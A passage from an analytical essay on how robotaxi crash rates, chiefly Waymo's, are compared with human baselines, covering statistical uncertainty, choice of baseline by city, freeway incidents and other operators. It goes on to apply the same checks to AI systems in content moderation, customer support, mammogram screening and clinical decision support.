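If the human baseline is wrong, more miles can make an analyst more certain of a benefit that doesn't exist. Suppose a system crashes as often as people do, but an error inflates the estimated human rate by 25%. The apparent rate ratio is then 0.8. If the system has 80 crashes over a distance where the inflated human rate would give 100, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.63 to just under 1.00. With ten times the mileage, it runs from 0.75 to 0.86, and with a hundred times, from 0.78 to 0.82.

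Random error in a rate is roughly ±1.96 / √(number of crashes). Kalra and Paddock used this to calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% takes 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes give a margin of error of about 14%, and four times as many would halve it. That margin is already close to the 10% error in human mileage considered earlier, so better data on human driving would now improve the injury-crash comparison about as much as many more robotaxi miles.

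The same distinction applies to the human rate. The human rate for fatal crashes is based on 4,895 vehicles, which leaves a random error of only about 3%, so Waymo is right that more human data would hardly narrow the interval. But Kalra and Paddock warn against treating the human rate as a known constant. It depends on estimates of unreported crashes, and it changes as cars and roads improve. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and adding more human miles would not correct a baseline taken from the wrong year.

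### Old software and new cities

Waymo's main results pool all its driverless miles across software and hardware releases. The company argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. About four-fifths of the miles through June 2026 were driven in 2025 or later.

If each release has its own constant crash rate, the total count pooled across releases still follows a Poisson distribution. The interval is then correct for the average crash rate across releases, weighted by miles, but that average may differ from the rate of the current release, which is the one passengers ride with.

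Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles with 0.5 injury crashes per million, then installs a software release that doubles the rate and drives another 20 million. The pooled rate rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. Looking at the new release alone would reveal the problem, because it would have about 20 injury crashes instead of 10. Fatal crashes would take longer to reveal a problem, because even a release with twice the human rate would have a 41% chance of none in 20 million miles.

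Real changes between years can be just as hard to confirm. In the figures from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell by a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Those rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes, and chance would produce a fall at least that large more than one time in ten. Waymo uses a separate approval process, including simulation, to judge each release before it carries passengers. Crash records can show afterwards whether that process worked on average, but they provide little evidence about any single release.

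Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in the cities where Waymo expands next. Waymo began service in Dallas in February 2026, according to its *From the road* (2026), so it has driven few miles there compared with Phoenix. At Waymo's average human baseline, about five million miles in a new city would be enough to confirm an injury-crash rate half the human one. Five million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the fatal-crash rate was below 60 per 100 million miles, which is 27 times the human rate, so any claim about deaths in a new city must rely on evidence from the older ones.

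### Faults that the whole fleet shares

Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently. If one person misjudges a flooded road, another may still turn back. Cars running the same software may all make the same mistake, so a single condition could cause many crashes at once. This breaks the Poisson model's assumption that one crash doesn't make another more likely.

In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 of its automated driving systems because the software might slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it (NHTSA, 2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the recall followed one incident and that regulators estimated that all the vehicles had the defect. This means that every car might have responded badly to the same flood, not that every car would have crashed.

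Past miles are weak evidence about a fault of this kind, because dry miles don't test it. The strength of the evidence depends on how many floods the fleet has driven through. If it has driven through ten severe floods without a death, the upper 95% bound on the chance of a deadly failure in the next one is still 26%, whether the cars drove one million or one billion miles between floods. The same reasoning applies to a power cut that darkens a city's traffic lights, or to a software update that fails on every car on the same morning.

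One advantage of a shared fault is that the company can fix the whole fleet with one update, whereas no one can correct every human driver overnight. The fix doesn't always work. Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin after a software recall. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road miles with simulations and tests of particular scenarios. These are especially useful for finding shared faults because a company can test flood conditions a thousand times without waiting for a real flood, but they only cover hazards that someone has thought to test.

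## Checking the published comparisons for robotaxis

Nearly all the detailed comparisons of robotaxis with human drivers are about Waymo, because most of its competitors don't publish their driverless mileage. The three most important are a journal article by Waymo's researchers, the company's data page, and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues.

### Three analyses of one fleet

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. It uses Waymo's federal crash reports, builds human baselines from police records and state mileage data, and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Compared with the human baseline, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these collisions involving an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer involving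 an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and no crash type was significantly more frequent.

For the rarer crash types, the lack of a statistically significant increase is weak evidence that Waymo's cars do no worse than human drivers. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, against about 2.5 expected at the human rate. The interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's true rate could be far below the human rate or far above it. Waymo's later data, through June 2026, are clearer, with 9 injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected at its baseline rate.

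Waymo's data page applies much the same method to 271.3 million miles. The 82% reduction in injury crashes (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and the 95% reduction in serious ones come from this page.

A recent deterioration may not show up in a pooled record, but comparing successive updates gives a rough check. In its June post, which covered about 220 million miles through March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes than expected, and in the next update it reported 55 fewer. The rounded percentages imply that people would have had about eight serious crashes over the miles added in those three months and that Waymo's cars had none, although late police reports could still add some. Injury crashes in the same three months were about 79% to 87% below the baseline. These figures show no sign that the newest miles are worse than the older ones.

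For the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records and removed duplicates and incidents that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 crashes (22%) to be reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo had 89 of these, 64 of them in driverless operation. The resulting rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%).

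All three analyses use Waymo's own crash reports and mileage, and the miles in the two studies are part of the 271.3 million, so they are not independent tests of the cars. Agreement between them is useful evidence about the choice of human baseline and the definition of a crash, but it could not reveal a crash that Waymo failed to report or an error in the mileage.

The results by city show where the analyses disagree.

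| City | Waymo's miles through June 2026 | Injury crashes, Waymo's data page | Injury crashes, IIHS | All police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 71% lower | 81% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 90% lower | 76% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 65% lower | 77% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 84% lower | None in 0.6 million miles | 4% higher |
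| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 87% lower | Not studied | Not studied |

The IIHS result for Austin is almost uninformative because it compares only two crashes with 1.9 expected. The true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high. The discrepancy in San Francisco is harder to dismiss. The city has the largest crash reduction on Waymo's data page but the smallest in the IIHS study, excluding Austin.

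Waymo's injury crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human baselines range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reductions therefore differ between cities mostly because the human baselines differ. If the Phoenix baseline, the lowest of the five, applied everywhere, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 66% instead of 82%.

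### How much depends on judging which crashes count

The 68% figure depends on judging, from a company's description of a crash, whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 372 driverless Waymo crashes and classed 25 as police-reportable, 39 as possibly so and 308 as too minor to report.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Compared with the human rate |
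|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable only | 25 | 88% lower |
| Police-reportable and possibly so | 64 | 68% lower |
| All | 372 | 83% higher |

The last row is unfair to Waymo because it compares every scrape with crashes that people reported, but it shows how much the result depends on the classification. For Waymo's rate to equal the human one, the readers would have had to misjudge about 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded. Errors on that scale are unlikely, because three people coded the descriptions and settled disagreements by discussion. A smaller error is possible, and misjudging 37 of the excluded crashes would lower the reduction to 50%.

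The study checks these judgements against police involvement. Across all operators, the federal records mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes classed as reportable, 42% of those classed as possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues infer that their count of reportable crashes is, if anything, too high. But the excluded group is so large that 16% of it is still many crashes. If the same percentages held for Waymo's driverless cars, police would have been involved in about 83 crashes, compared with the 64 crashes in the published comparison. Using that count, the reduction would be 59%. This test is probably too harsh, because police may get involved in a minor robotaxi crash when they would ignore a similar one between two private cars.

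### The mix of cities

Pooling cities can distort a comparison in the same way as pooling road types. Waymo did 56% of its driving in the IIHS study in Phoenix, where people did 43% of theirs, and only 10% in Los Angeles, where people did 41%. To test the total, apply each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there, in millions:

Phoenix: 28.2 × 4.63 = 131

San Francisco: 16.0 × 2.40 = 38

Los Angeles: 5.2 × 4.01 = 21

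Austin: 0.6 × 3.48 = 2

Human drivers with Waymo's mix of cities would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, so the mix of cities hardly matters. Matching by year as well raises the expected number to about 206 and the reduction to 69%.

This is partly luck, because Waymo drove a disproportionate amount in both Phoenix, which had the highest human rate of the four cities, and San Francisco, which had the lowest, so the two distortions nearly cancelled. Weighted by the miles Waymo had driven in each of the same cities by June 2026, the human rate would be about 3.7 per million miles, 9% below the pooled 4.06. Anyone who repeats the study on newer data should therefore standardise by city first.

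The human mileage behind these rates also changed oddly between 2023 and 2024. The federal estimate for surface streets rose by 29% in the San Francisco area and fell by 18% in the Phoenix area, while police-reported crashes changed by less than 5% in both. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting. If mileage had stayed at its 2023 level in both places, Waymo's reduction, matched by city and year, would be about 41% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. The expected total would still be about 192, so errors of this kind can change one city's result by several points with little effect on the total.

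### Two human baselines for San Francisco

Waymo's data page lists 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco, while the IIHS study lists 1.27. Both are vehicle-level rates for surface streets, so the more than fivefold gap needs an explanation.

Part of the difference between Waymo's figure and IIHS's comes from the correction for unreported crashes, which Waymo applies and IIHS doesn't. Multiplying Waymo's baseline by 0.68 removes the correction and lowers the baseline from 6.71 to 4.56.

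| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's baseline | Without the correction for unreported crashes | IIHS | Remaining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.0 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 | 3.6 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two human rates agree almost exactly without the correction. The match is closer than expected, since other differences remain and must roughly cancel. It still rules out some explanations, because a general flaw in either method would show up in every city, and a fault in California's injury records would probably show up in Los Angeles too.

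Street weighting accounts for some of the remaining factor of 3.6. In the 2024 study of map cells, it raised the injury baseline in San Francisco by 38%. Dividing 4.56 by 1.38 to remove that effect gives 3.3 and reduces the remaining factor to 2.6. Waymo (2025) reports in the release notes for its data page that the effect for all its cities combined is 18% to 29%, depending on the outcome.

The different baseline years explain a little more of the gap. As of September 2025, Waymo's data files used a human baseline from 2022, while IIHS averaged 2022 to 2024. The IIHS rate for 2022 alone is 1.39, about 9% above its three-year average, and using it lowers the factor to 2.4. If Waymo still used 2022 data in June 2026, its claim to compare its cars with people "over the same period" was wrong.

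Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the geographic boundaries. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars were driving roughly within the city. Waymo used data for the County of San Francisco, which covers only the city. In Los Angeles and Phoenix, the county and the urbanised area overlap much more.

A rough calculation shows how much more dangerous the city would have to be than its surroundings for the boundaries to explain the difference in rates. If the city has a fifth of the area's surface-street miles and an injury rate of 3.3 per million miles, the rest of the area would need a rate of about 0.9 for the overall average to be 1.39. The city would then be between three and four times as dangerous per mile as its surroundings. That is a big difference, but it could arise between dense streets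 with many junctions and neighbouring suburbs. If the city had a third of the miles, it would have to be nearly eight times as dangerous, which is hard to believe.

Anyone can settle this with Waymo's downloads, which list human crashes and human miles for each map cell. Adding up the San Francisco cells gives an unweighted rate for the city. The calculation would be worth repeating as the service spreads, because Waymo has merged its Bay Area service zones, and every mile its cars drive in a quieter suburb should lower the weighted baseline.

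### Why the reductions stay fairly close

The human baselines differ by a factor of 5.3, but the reductions in injury crashes are closer, at 90% and 76%, partly because Waymo's own rate also differs. It is 0.67 per million miles on the data page and 0.31 in the IIHS study. Waymo counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, while IIHS excluded crashes it thought too slight for a police report, such as one where someone complained of pain and then left the scene. This exclusion removed 34 of the 69 crashes with a minor or moderate injury across all operators.

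Waymo's data page counts the company's own slight injuries and raises the human count to match, so both rates are higher there than in the IIHS study. For all cities together, Waymo's rate is 2.4 times as high and the human rate is 2.5 times as high. Because the two rates rise by similar factors, the overall reductions are nearly equal, at 82% and 81%. This is partly chance, since some of the human increase comes from street weighting and boundaries rather than unreported crashes.

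Percentage reductions also make the San Francisco results look closer than they are. A 90% reduction leaves 10% of the human rate, while a 76% reduction leaves 24%, more than twice as much. But the 76% figure, from IIHS, is based on five crashes and has an interval of about 43% to 92%, so the two results are compatible.

The choice of San Francisco baseline matters most for the number of crashes avoided. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided in all five cities, about 498 depend on the figure of 6.71. If people in San Francisco had the IIHS rate, raised by the same correction for unreported crashes, the baseline would be 1.87. Waymo's reduction in the city would then be 64%, its overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 71%, and the total number of injury crashes avoided would fall to about 440. The true number avoided is probably well above 440, because the IIHS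 rate covers quieter places where Waymo hardly drove.

Waymo's reduction of only 35% for all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco probably reflects gaps in the police records of minor human crashes. Comparison with other cities gives a rough idea of the size of those gaps. Injury crashes make up 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco area, 41% in Austin, which has the same damage threshold, and 29% in Phoenix, where the threshold is lower. If San Francisco's records had the same proportions as Austin's, the human rate would be about 3.1 and Waymo's reduction about 50%. With Phoenix's proportions, the reduction would be about 64%.

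In June 2025 Waymo stopped showing results for police-reported crashes on its website, citing this gap in California's data. The reason is sound, but the website no longer shows the outcome on which the company's advantage in San Francisco looks smallest. The numbers can still be downloaded.

### Slow streets and dark hours

Nobody has adjusted these comparisons for speed limits. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo had no crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph, where human drivers had at least 20% of theirs. Waymo's cars probably drive a larger share of their miles on slow streets, but no one can say how much larger without data on human mileage by speed limit.

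A deliberately severe calculation bounds the error this could cause. It removes every crash on roads with speed limits above 45 mph from the human count, including a proportionate share of crashes with no recorded limit, but keeps all the miles driven on those roads in the denominator. The human rate falls from 4.06 to about 3.0, which understates the human rate on the remaining roads. Waymo's rate is still 58% below that figure.

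Crashes are milder on slow streets. Teoh and colleagues judged 18% of the driverless and supervised vehicles' crashes on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less to be reportable, compared with 44% on roads with limits above 45 mph. But slow streets don't necessarily have fewer crashes per mile, as the figures for Teslas on local roads showed, so a baseline matched by speed limit might even have a higher crash rate. A difference in speed limits is therefore a bigger worry for the reductions in injuries than for the reductions in all crashes.

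A new study helps explain why 41% of Waymo's crashes happen in darkness, compared with 27% of people's. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reprints a company post about the study, which matches Waymo's driving with human driving by place, day of the week and hour. People do about 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 am, but their crash rates in those hours are two to six times the average. Waymo's cars do roughly four times as large a share of their driving overnight. If that means 6% of their miles fall in those four hours, adjusting for this difference alone should raise the human baseline by 5% to 23%.

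Over 127 million miles, the study found 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had at the same places and times, 189 of them between 8 pm and 4 am. Waymo's rate was lower in every period. That is 2.8 fewer injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.1 on the data page, which doesn't match the human baseline to Waymo's driving by hour. The two figures cover different cities and periods, but their similarity suggests that night driving doesn't explain Waymo's advantage. A large part of the reduction still comes from hours when many human drivers on the road are tired or drunk, so a sober passenger travelling at noon benefits less.

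### Freeways

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, but its cars now also drive on freeways. The company launched freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported their return in July.

Waymo's short return to freeways ended in California on 11 November 2026, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred it from them, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On Highway 280, another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California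 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Highway 101 incidents. They therefore don't add to its crash rate. A regulator can reasonably act before a car hits a road worker, and here the regulator relied on incidents without a crash, which the published comparisons leave out.

Waymo describes the 271.3 million miles as its driverless driving in the five cities, and says the comparison covers surface streets. Dividing the 841 injury crashes avoided by the difference between the two rates, 3.10 per million miles, gives 271 million miles, so the comparison uses the whole total as its denominator. The published totals don't show whether that total already excludes freeway miles or Waymo has compared some freeway driving with the higher human crash rate on streets.

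The second possibility would inflate the reported reduction only slightly. If freeways made up a tenth of the miles, and people had 2.5 times as many injury crashes per mile on streets as on freeways, the correct baseline would be 6% lower and the reduction would be 81% instead of 82%. If freeways made up a fifth of the miles, the reduction would still be about 80%. The company could resolve this uncertainty with a brief clarification.

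A separate result for freeways will take a long time, at least for deaths, because people have fewer fatal crashes per mile there. The post that Awan reprints also describes a study of 50 urban areas, in which the human rate of fatal crashes was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. Confirming that a system halves fatal crashes would take about 880 million miles at the street rate used earlier and about two billion at the freeway rate.

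### What the critics say

When Waymo launched its freeway service, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, accepted that the company could credibly claim to be on its way to being safer than human drivers. But he warned that miles at low speeds "don't necessarily predict what happens at high speeds", Hoodline (2025) reported. Waymo's excellent record on streets did not predict that its cars would keep driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo says it relies on its approval process, not the street record, to decide whether its cars are ready for a new setting. Two halts in seven months are stronger evidence against that process than against the crash statistics.

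Koopman's other objection concerns foresight. Discussing an emergency stop near a school, he told Axios that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the morning drop-off or chosen another route, and so would not have needed to stop in a panic. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but a worse safety record. Federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

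The objection is strong against simulations but weaker against a rate per mile, because a driver who avoids emergencies has a lower rate. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate. But school zones at drop-off time make up a tiny part of the 271.3 million miles, so a real weakness there could easily go unnoticed in the total. Testing for one would require counting how often the cars and human drivers pass a school at those hours.

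Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. At the time, the company claimed 92% fewer serious crashes over 170 million miles. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, that NHTSA can investigate discrepancies, and that a missing crash of this kind is highly unlikely. This is persuasive about whether serious crashes are reported, since they leave behind police reports and injured people, but less persuasive about the details of those crashes, because Waymo writes the descriptions.

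Jang measured how much those descriptions can mislead. In a sample of more serious crashes from all operators, the coded damage data showed 26 in which the automated car struck the other party. A language model that read only the written descriptions identified 7 of them, although it was told to go by the point of contact. Descriptions also often leave out facts that the operator recorded elsewhere on the form. Of 512 crashes in which the form listed a police agency, the model classed 240 as too minor to report, and in 237 of those the description did not mention the police.

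The IIHS readers worked from the same kind of text but don't seem to have made the same mistake. They identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in 14% of reportable crashes, compared with 11% in Jang's coded data and 4% from the model. The risk will grow if future studies use software to read the reports. This may become necessary because of the number of reports, and Teoh and colleagues call their own method unsustainable.

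In its June post, Waymo quotes Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, who thinks the consistency of its results across cities strengthens the conclusions. That consistency is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on any single city, but it wouldn't reveal an error common to all of them, such as one in the national correction for unreported crashes. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concludes in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. His colleagues write in their paper that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a robotaxi service safe.

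### Operators that publish little or no mileage

None of this evidence applies to other companies. IIHS considers it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash without knowing their mileage. Their driverless crashes are also easy to miss because companies record the driver differently. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, entered a remote operator. A search for "none" in the 2021–2024 records returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined.

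A crash count without mileage still allows one calculation, the distance at which the operator would match human drivers:

break-even miles = number of crashes / human crash rate

Teoh and colleagues found 32 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco. To match the human rate of 2.40 per million miles, Cruise would have needed about 13 million driverless miles in the city. Waymo drove about 2.5 million there up to the end of 2023. Since police in San Francisco seem to miss many minor crashes, a fairer human rate might be twice as high, but Cruise would still have needed almost 7 million miles. The calculation gives the mileage Cruise would have had to report to prove it was no worse than people, but it can't show that Cruise was worse.

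Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, 10 of them police-reportable. At the human rate, ten crashes correspond to about 2.5 million miles, or between 1.2 and 4.5 million allowing for chance. But the records classed none of those ten as driverless, so even with a precise mileage, we could calculate a rate only for test cars with a person on board, which is no guide to Zoox's passenger service in late 2026.

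Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in 2025 after the IIHS study period ended, is in a similar position. Jang's comparison of crash types needs no mileage, but it can't yet provide the missing comparison either, because the national sample of human crashes stops at 2024 and about two-thirds of the 2,450 automated-driving incidents fall outside the years the sample covers. Tesla's data on supervised driving can't substitute for a comparison of its robotaxis with human drivers.

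Even if a small fleet published all its data, it would struggle to show that it was safer than human drivers. At the pooled IIHS rate, people have about two police-reported crashes in 500,000 miles, so a robotaxi service that had none over that distance could still be as dangerous as a human driver. It would need about 740,000 miles without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. Waymo had two crashes in its first half-million miles in Austin, which looked no better than human driving. At 21 million miles, its injury rate there was 84% below the baseline.

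Without mileage figures for Zoox and Tesla, there is no basis for claiming that their crash rates are higher or lower than Waymo's. The mileage reports that Teoh and colleagues recommend would provide one. Their study also suggests that NHTSA prohibit companies from redacting entire crash descriptions. The operators already have to know where their cars are, so they could publish their mileage now.

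## Applying the same checks to AI systems outside driving

A company can claim that its AI makes fewer errors than people at reading scans, answering customers or writing code in the same way a robotaxi operator does, by dividing the number of errors by the amount of work. The unit of work is harder to choose than in driving, and the AI and people rarely get the same work. But researchers outside driving can sometimes randomly assign who works with the AI, which removes much of the need for adjustment.

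### What replaces the mile

The natural unit for an incident rate is usually one case, such as a scan, a patient visit or a reported post, but hours, sessions and whole tasks are also possible. As with miles and hours on the road, the choice can reverse the result. For example, a system that makes half as many errors per decision as a person, but eight times as many decisions per hour, makes four times as many errors per hour.

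| | Decisions per hour | Errors per decision | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 40 | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| Person | 5 | 1% | 0.05 |

A hospital with 1,000 scans to read should use the rate per decision, because the system would make 5 errors, compared with 10 for people. The hourly rate is more useful to whoever has to catch the errors. It also shows how much harm a fault can do before anyone stops it. If the error rate rose to 10% for an eight-hour shift, the system would make 32 errors, compared with 4 for a person.

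Speed also makes it easier to make more decisions. In this example, total errors fall only if the operator makes fewer than two automated decisions for each human decision replaced. The same condition applies to traffic that robotaxis add. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) describes a Meta employee's warning that faster systems can make mistakes at a greater scale. This can happen even if the system makes fewer mistakes per post.

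For a chatbot, the error rate per session may matter more than the rate per answer. If 1% of answers are wrong and errors are independent, 18% of 20-answer sessions contain at least one wrong answer. For code, counting faults per change can make an AI agent look better than it is if it splits work into smaller changes than a programmer does. Suppose an agent splits a job into ten changes, each with a 1% chance of a fault, and a programmer does it in two changes, each with a 4% chance. The agent has a quarter of the programmer's fault rate per change but averages 25% more faults per job.

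A single company's error rate can look very different with two reasonable denominators. People posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta removed less than 1% of them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. About 53 million of those removals were wrongful, which Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives as under 0.1% of all content but about one removal in ten. The first rate describes the risk to a typical post, and the second describes how far to trust a removal.

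Neither figure includes harmful posts that Meta left up. A moderator or a scan reader can make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, and can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Meta's wrongful removals fell by more than 90% after it adopted less restrictive rules in January 2025, but a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement is no better. Showing that a system makes fewer errors therefore requires counting both false alarms and misses.

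### Easy cases for the system, hard cases for people

A robotaxi operator chooses roads and hours, which are only loosely related to difficulty, but operators of other AI systems can sort work by difficulty itself. Meta, for example, uses language models to remove posts from the human review queue when Meta is sure they break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Its reviewers then see a larger share of difficult posts.

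Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and people get 1% of the easy cases wrong and 10% of the hard ones, for an overall error rate of 5.5%. If an AI system takes over the easy cases, the human error rate rises to 10%, even though people are no worse at either kind of case. If the system gets 2% of the easy cases wrong, its error rate is below the human average before and after the change, but twice the human rate on the same cases.

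| Human baseline | Human error rate | The system's 2% looks |
|---|---|---|
| People's remaining cases, all hard | 10% | 80% lower |
| All cases before the system arrived | 5.5% | 64% lower |
| The same easy cases | 1% | Twice as high |

Only the last comparison is fair. Total errors have risen from 5.5% to 6% of cases, but a dashboard that compares the system with the people working alongside it shows a large improvement. This is the same reversal that occurs with road types. An operator can guard against it by continuing to send people a random sample of the easy cases.

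Cases that an AI system hands to a person midway cause a related problem. Suppose an AI support agent finishes 900 of 1,000 cases with 9 errors and passes the other 100 to people, who get 15 wrong. The AI's own error rate is 1%, but the service's rate is 2.4%. If people working alone would have got 2% of all 1,000 cases wrong, the service makes more errors than they would have. People also receive the handed-over cases late, perhaps with an angry customer or a muddled record.

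Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds before impact, so a late takeover by the driver doesn't remove the crash from the count. A window that short could miss failures in support cases, which may go wrong an hour before anyone takes them over. Medical researchers count each patient in the group to which they were first assigned, a method called intention to treat. An operator could likewise count every case the AI started as the AI's, even if a person finished it.

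### Errors that nobody notices

Unlike a serious crash, which leaves damaged cars and usually a police report, a wrong diagnosis or a false answer may leave no trace. The recorded error rate therefore depends heavily on who is checking. If a system gets 2% of cases wrong and users notice a fifth of the errors, its recorded rate is 0.4%. If people get 1% wrong and others notice half of the errors, their recorded rate is 0.5%. The system's recorded rate is then 20% lower than people's, although its true error rate is twice as high. The bias could also run the other way, because staff may check a new tool more closely than a trusted colleague.

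Road researchers can estimate unreported crashes from surveys and insurance claims. For most AI systems, a practical substitute is to have experts review a random sample of cases without knowing which involved the AI. Another is to wait and see what happens to the patient or customer.

### AI-supported mammogram reading in Sweden

A Swedish breast screening trial randomly assigned whose scans got AI support, then followed participants for two years. Random assignment should make every risk factor about equally common in both groups, including those nobody has measured. Chance differences remain, but the confidence interval allows for them. In the driving comparisons, analysts had to adjust for such factors and could miss some.

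*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of the MASAI trial. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, radiologists read each mammogram twice, as is standard. In the other group, software scored the mammograms and helped radiologists look for cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The trial therefore compared radiologists with AI against radiologists without it, and can't show how the software would perform alone.

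The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

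| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard. But ecancer, a cancer news site, wrote that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, which the trial didn't establish. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction, a trial would need about 580,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as this one had.

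The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed during the follow-up without AI. Some may be dangerous tumours caught early, and others may never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would be a better test.

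The panel also reports that the reading workload fell by 44%. Radiologists with AI thus found about 2.3 times as many cancers per reading, which would matter to a clinic short of radiologists. A woman deciding whether to attend would care about the number found per woman, which was only about 1.3 times as high.

### An AI adviser in Nairobi clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red warning, but they make the final decision.

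Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The 57 clinicians with it handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The denominator is visits, and the study again compares people with AI to people without it.

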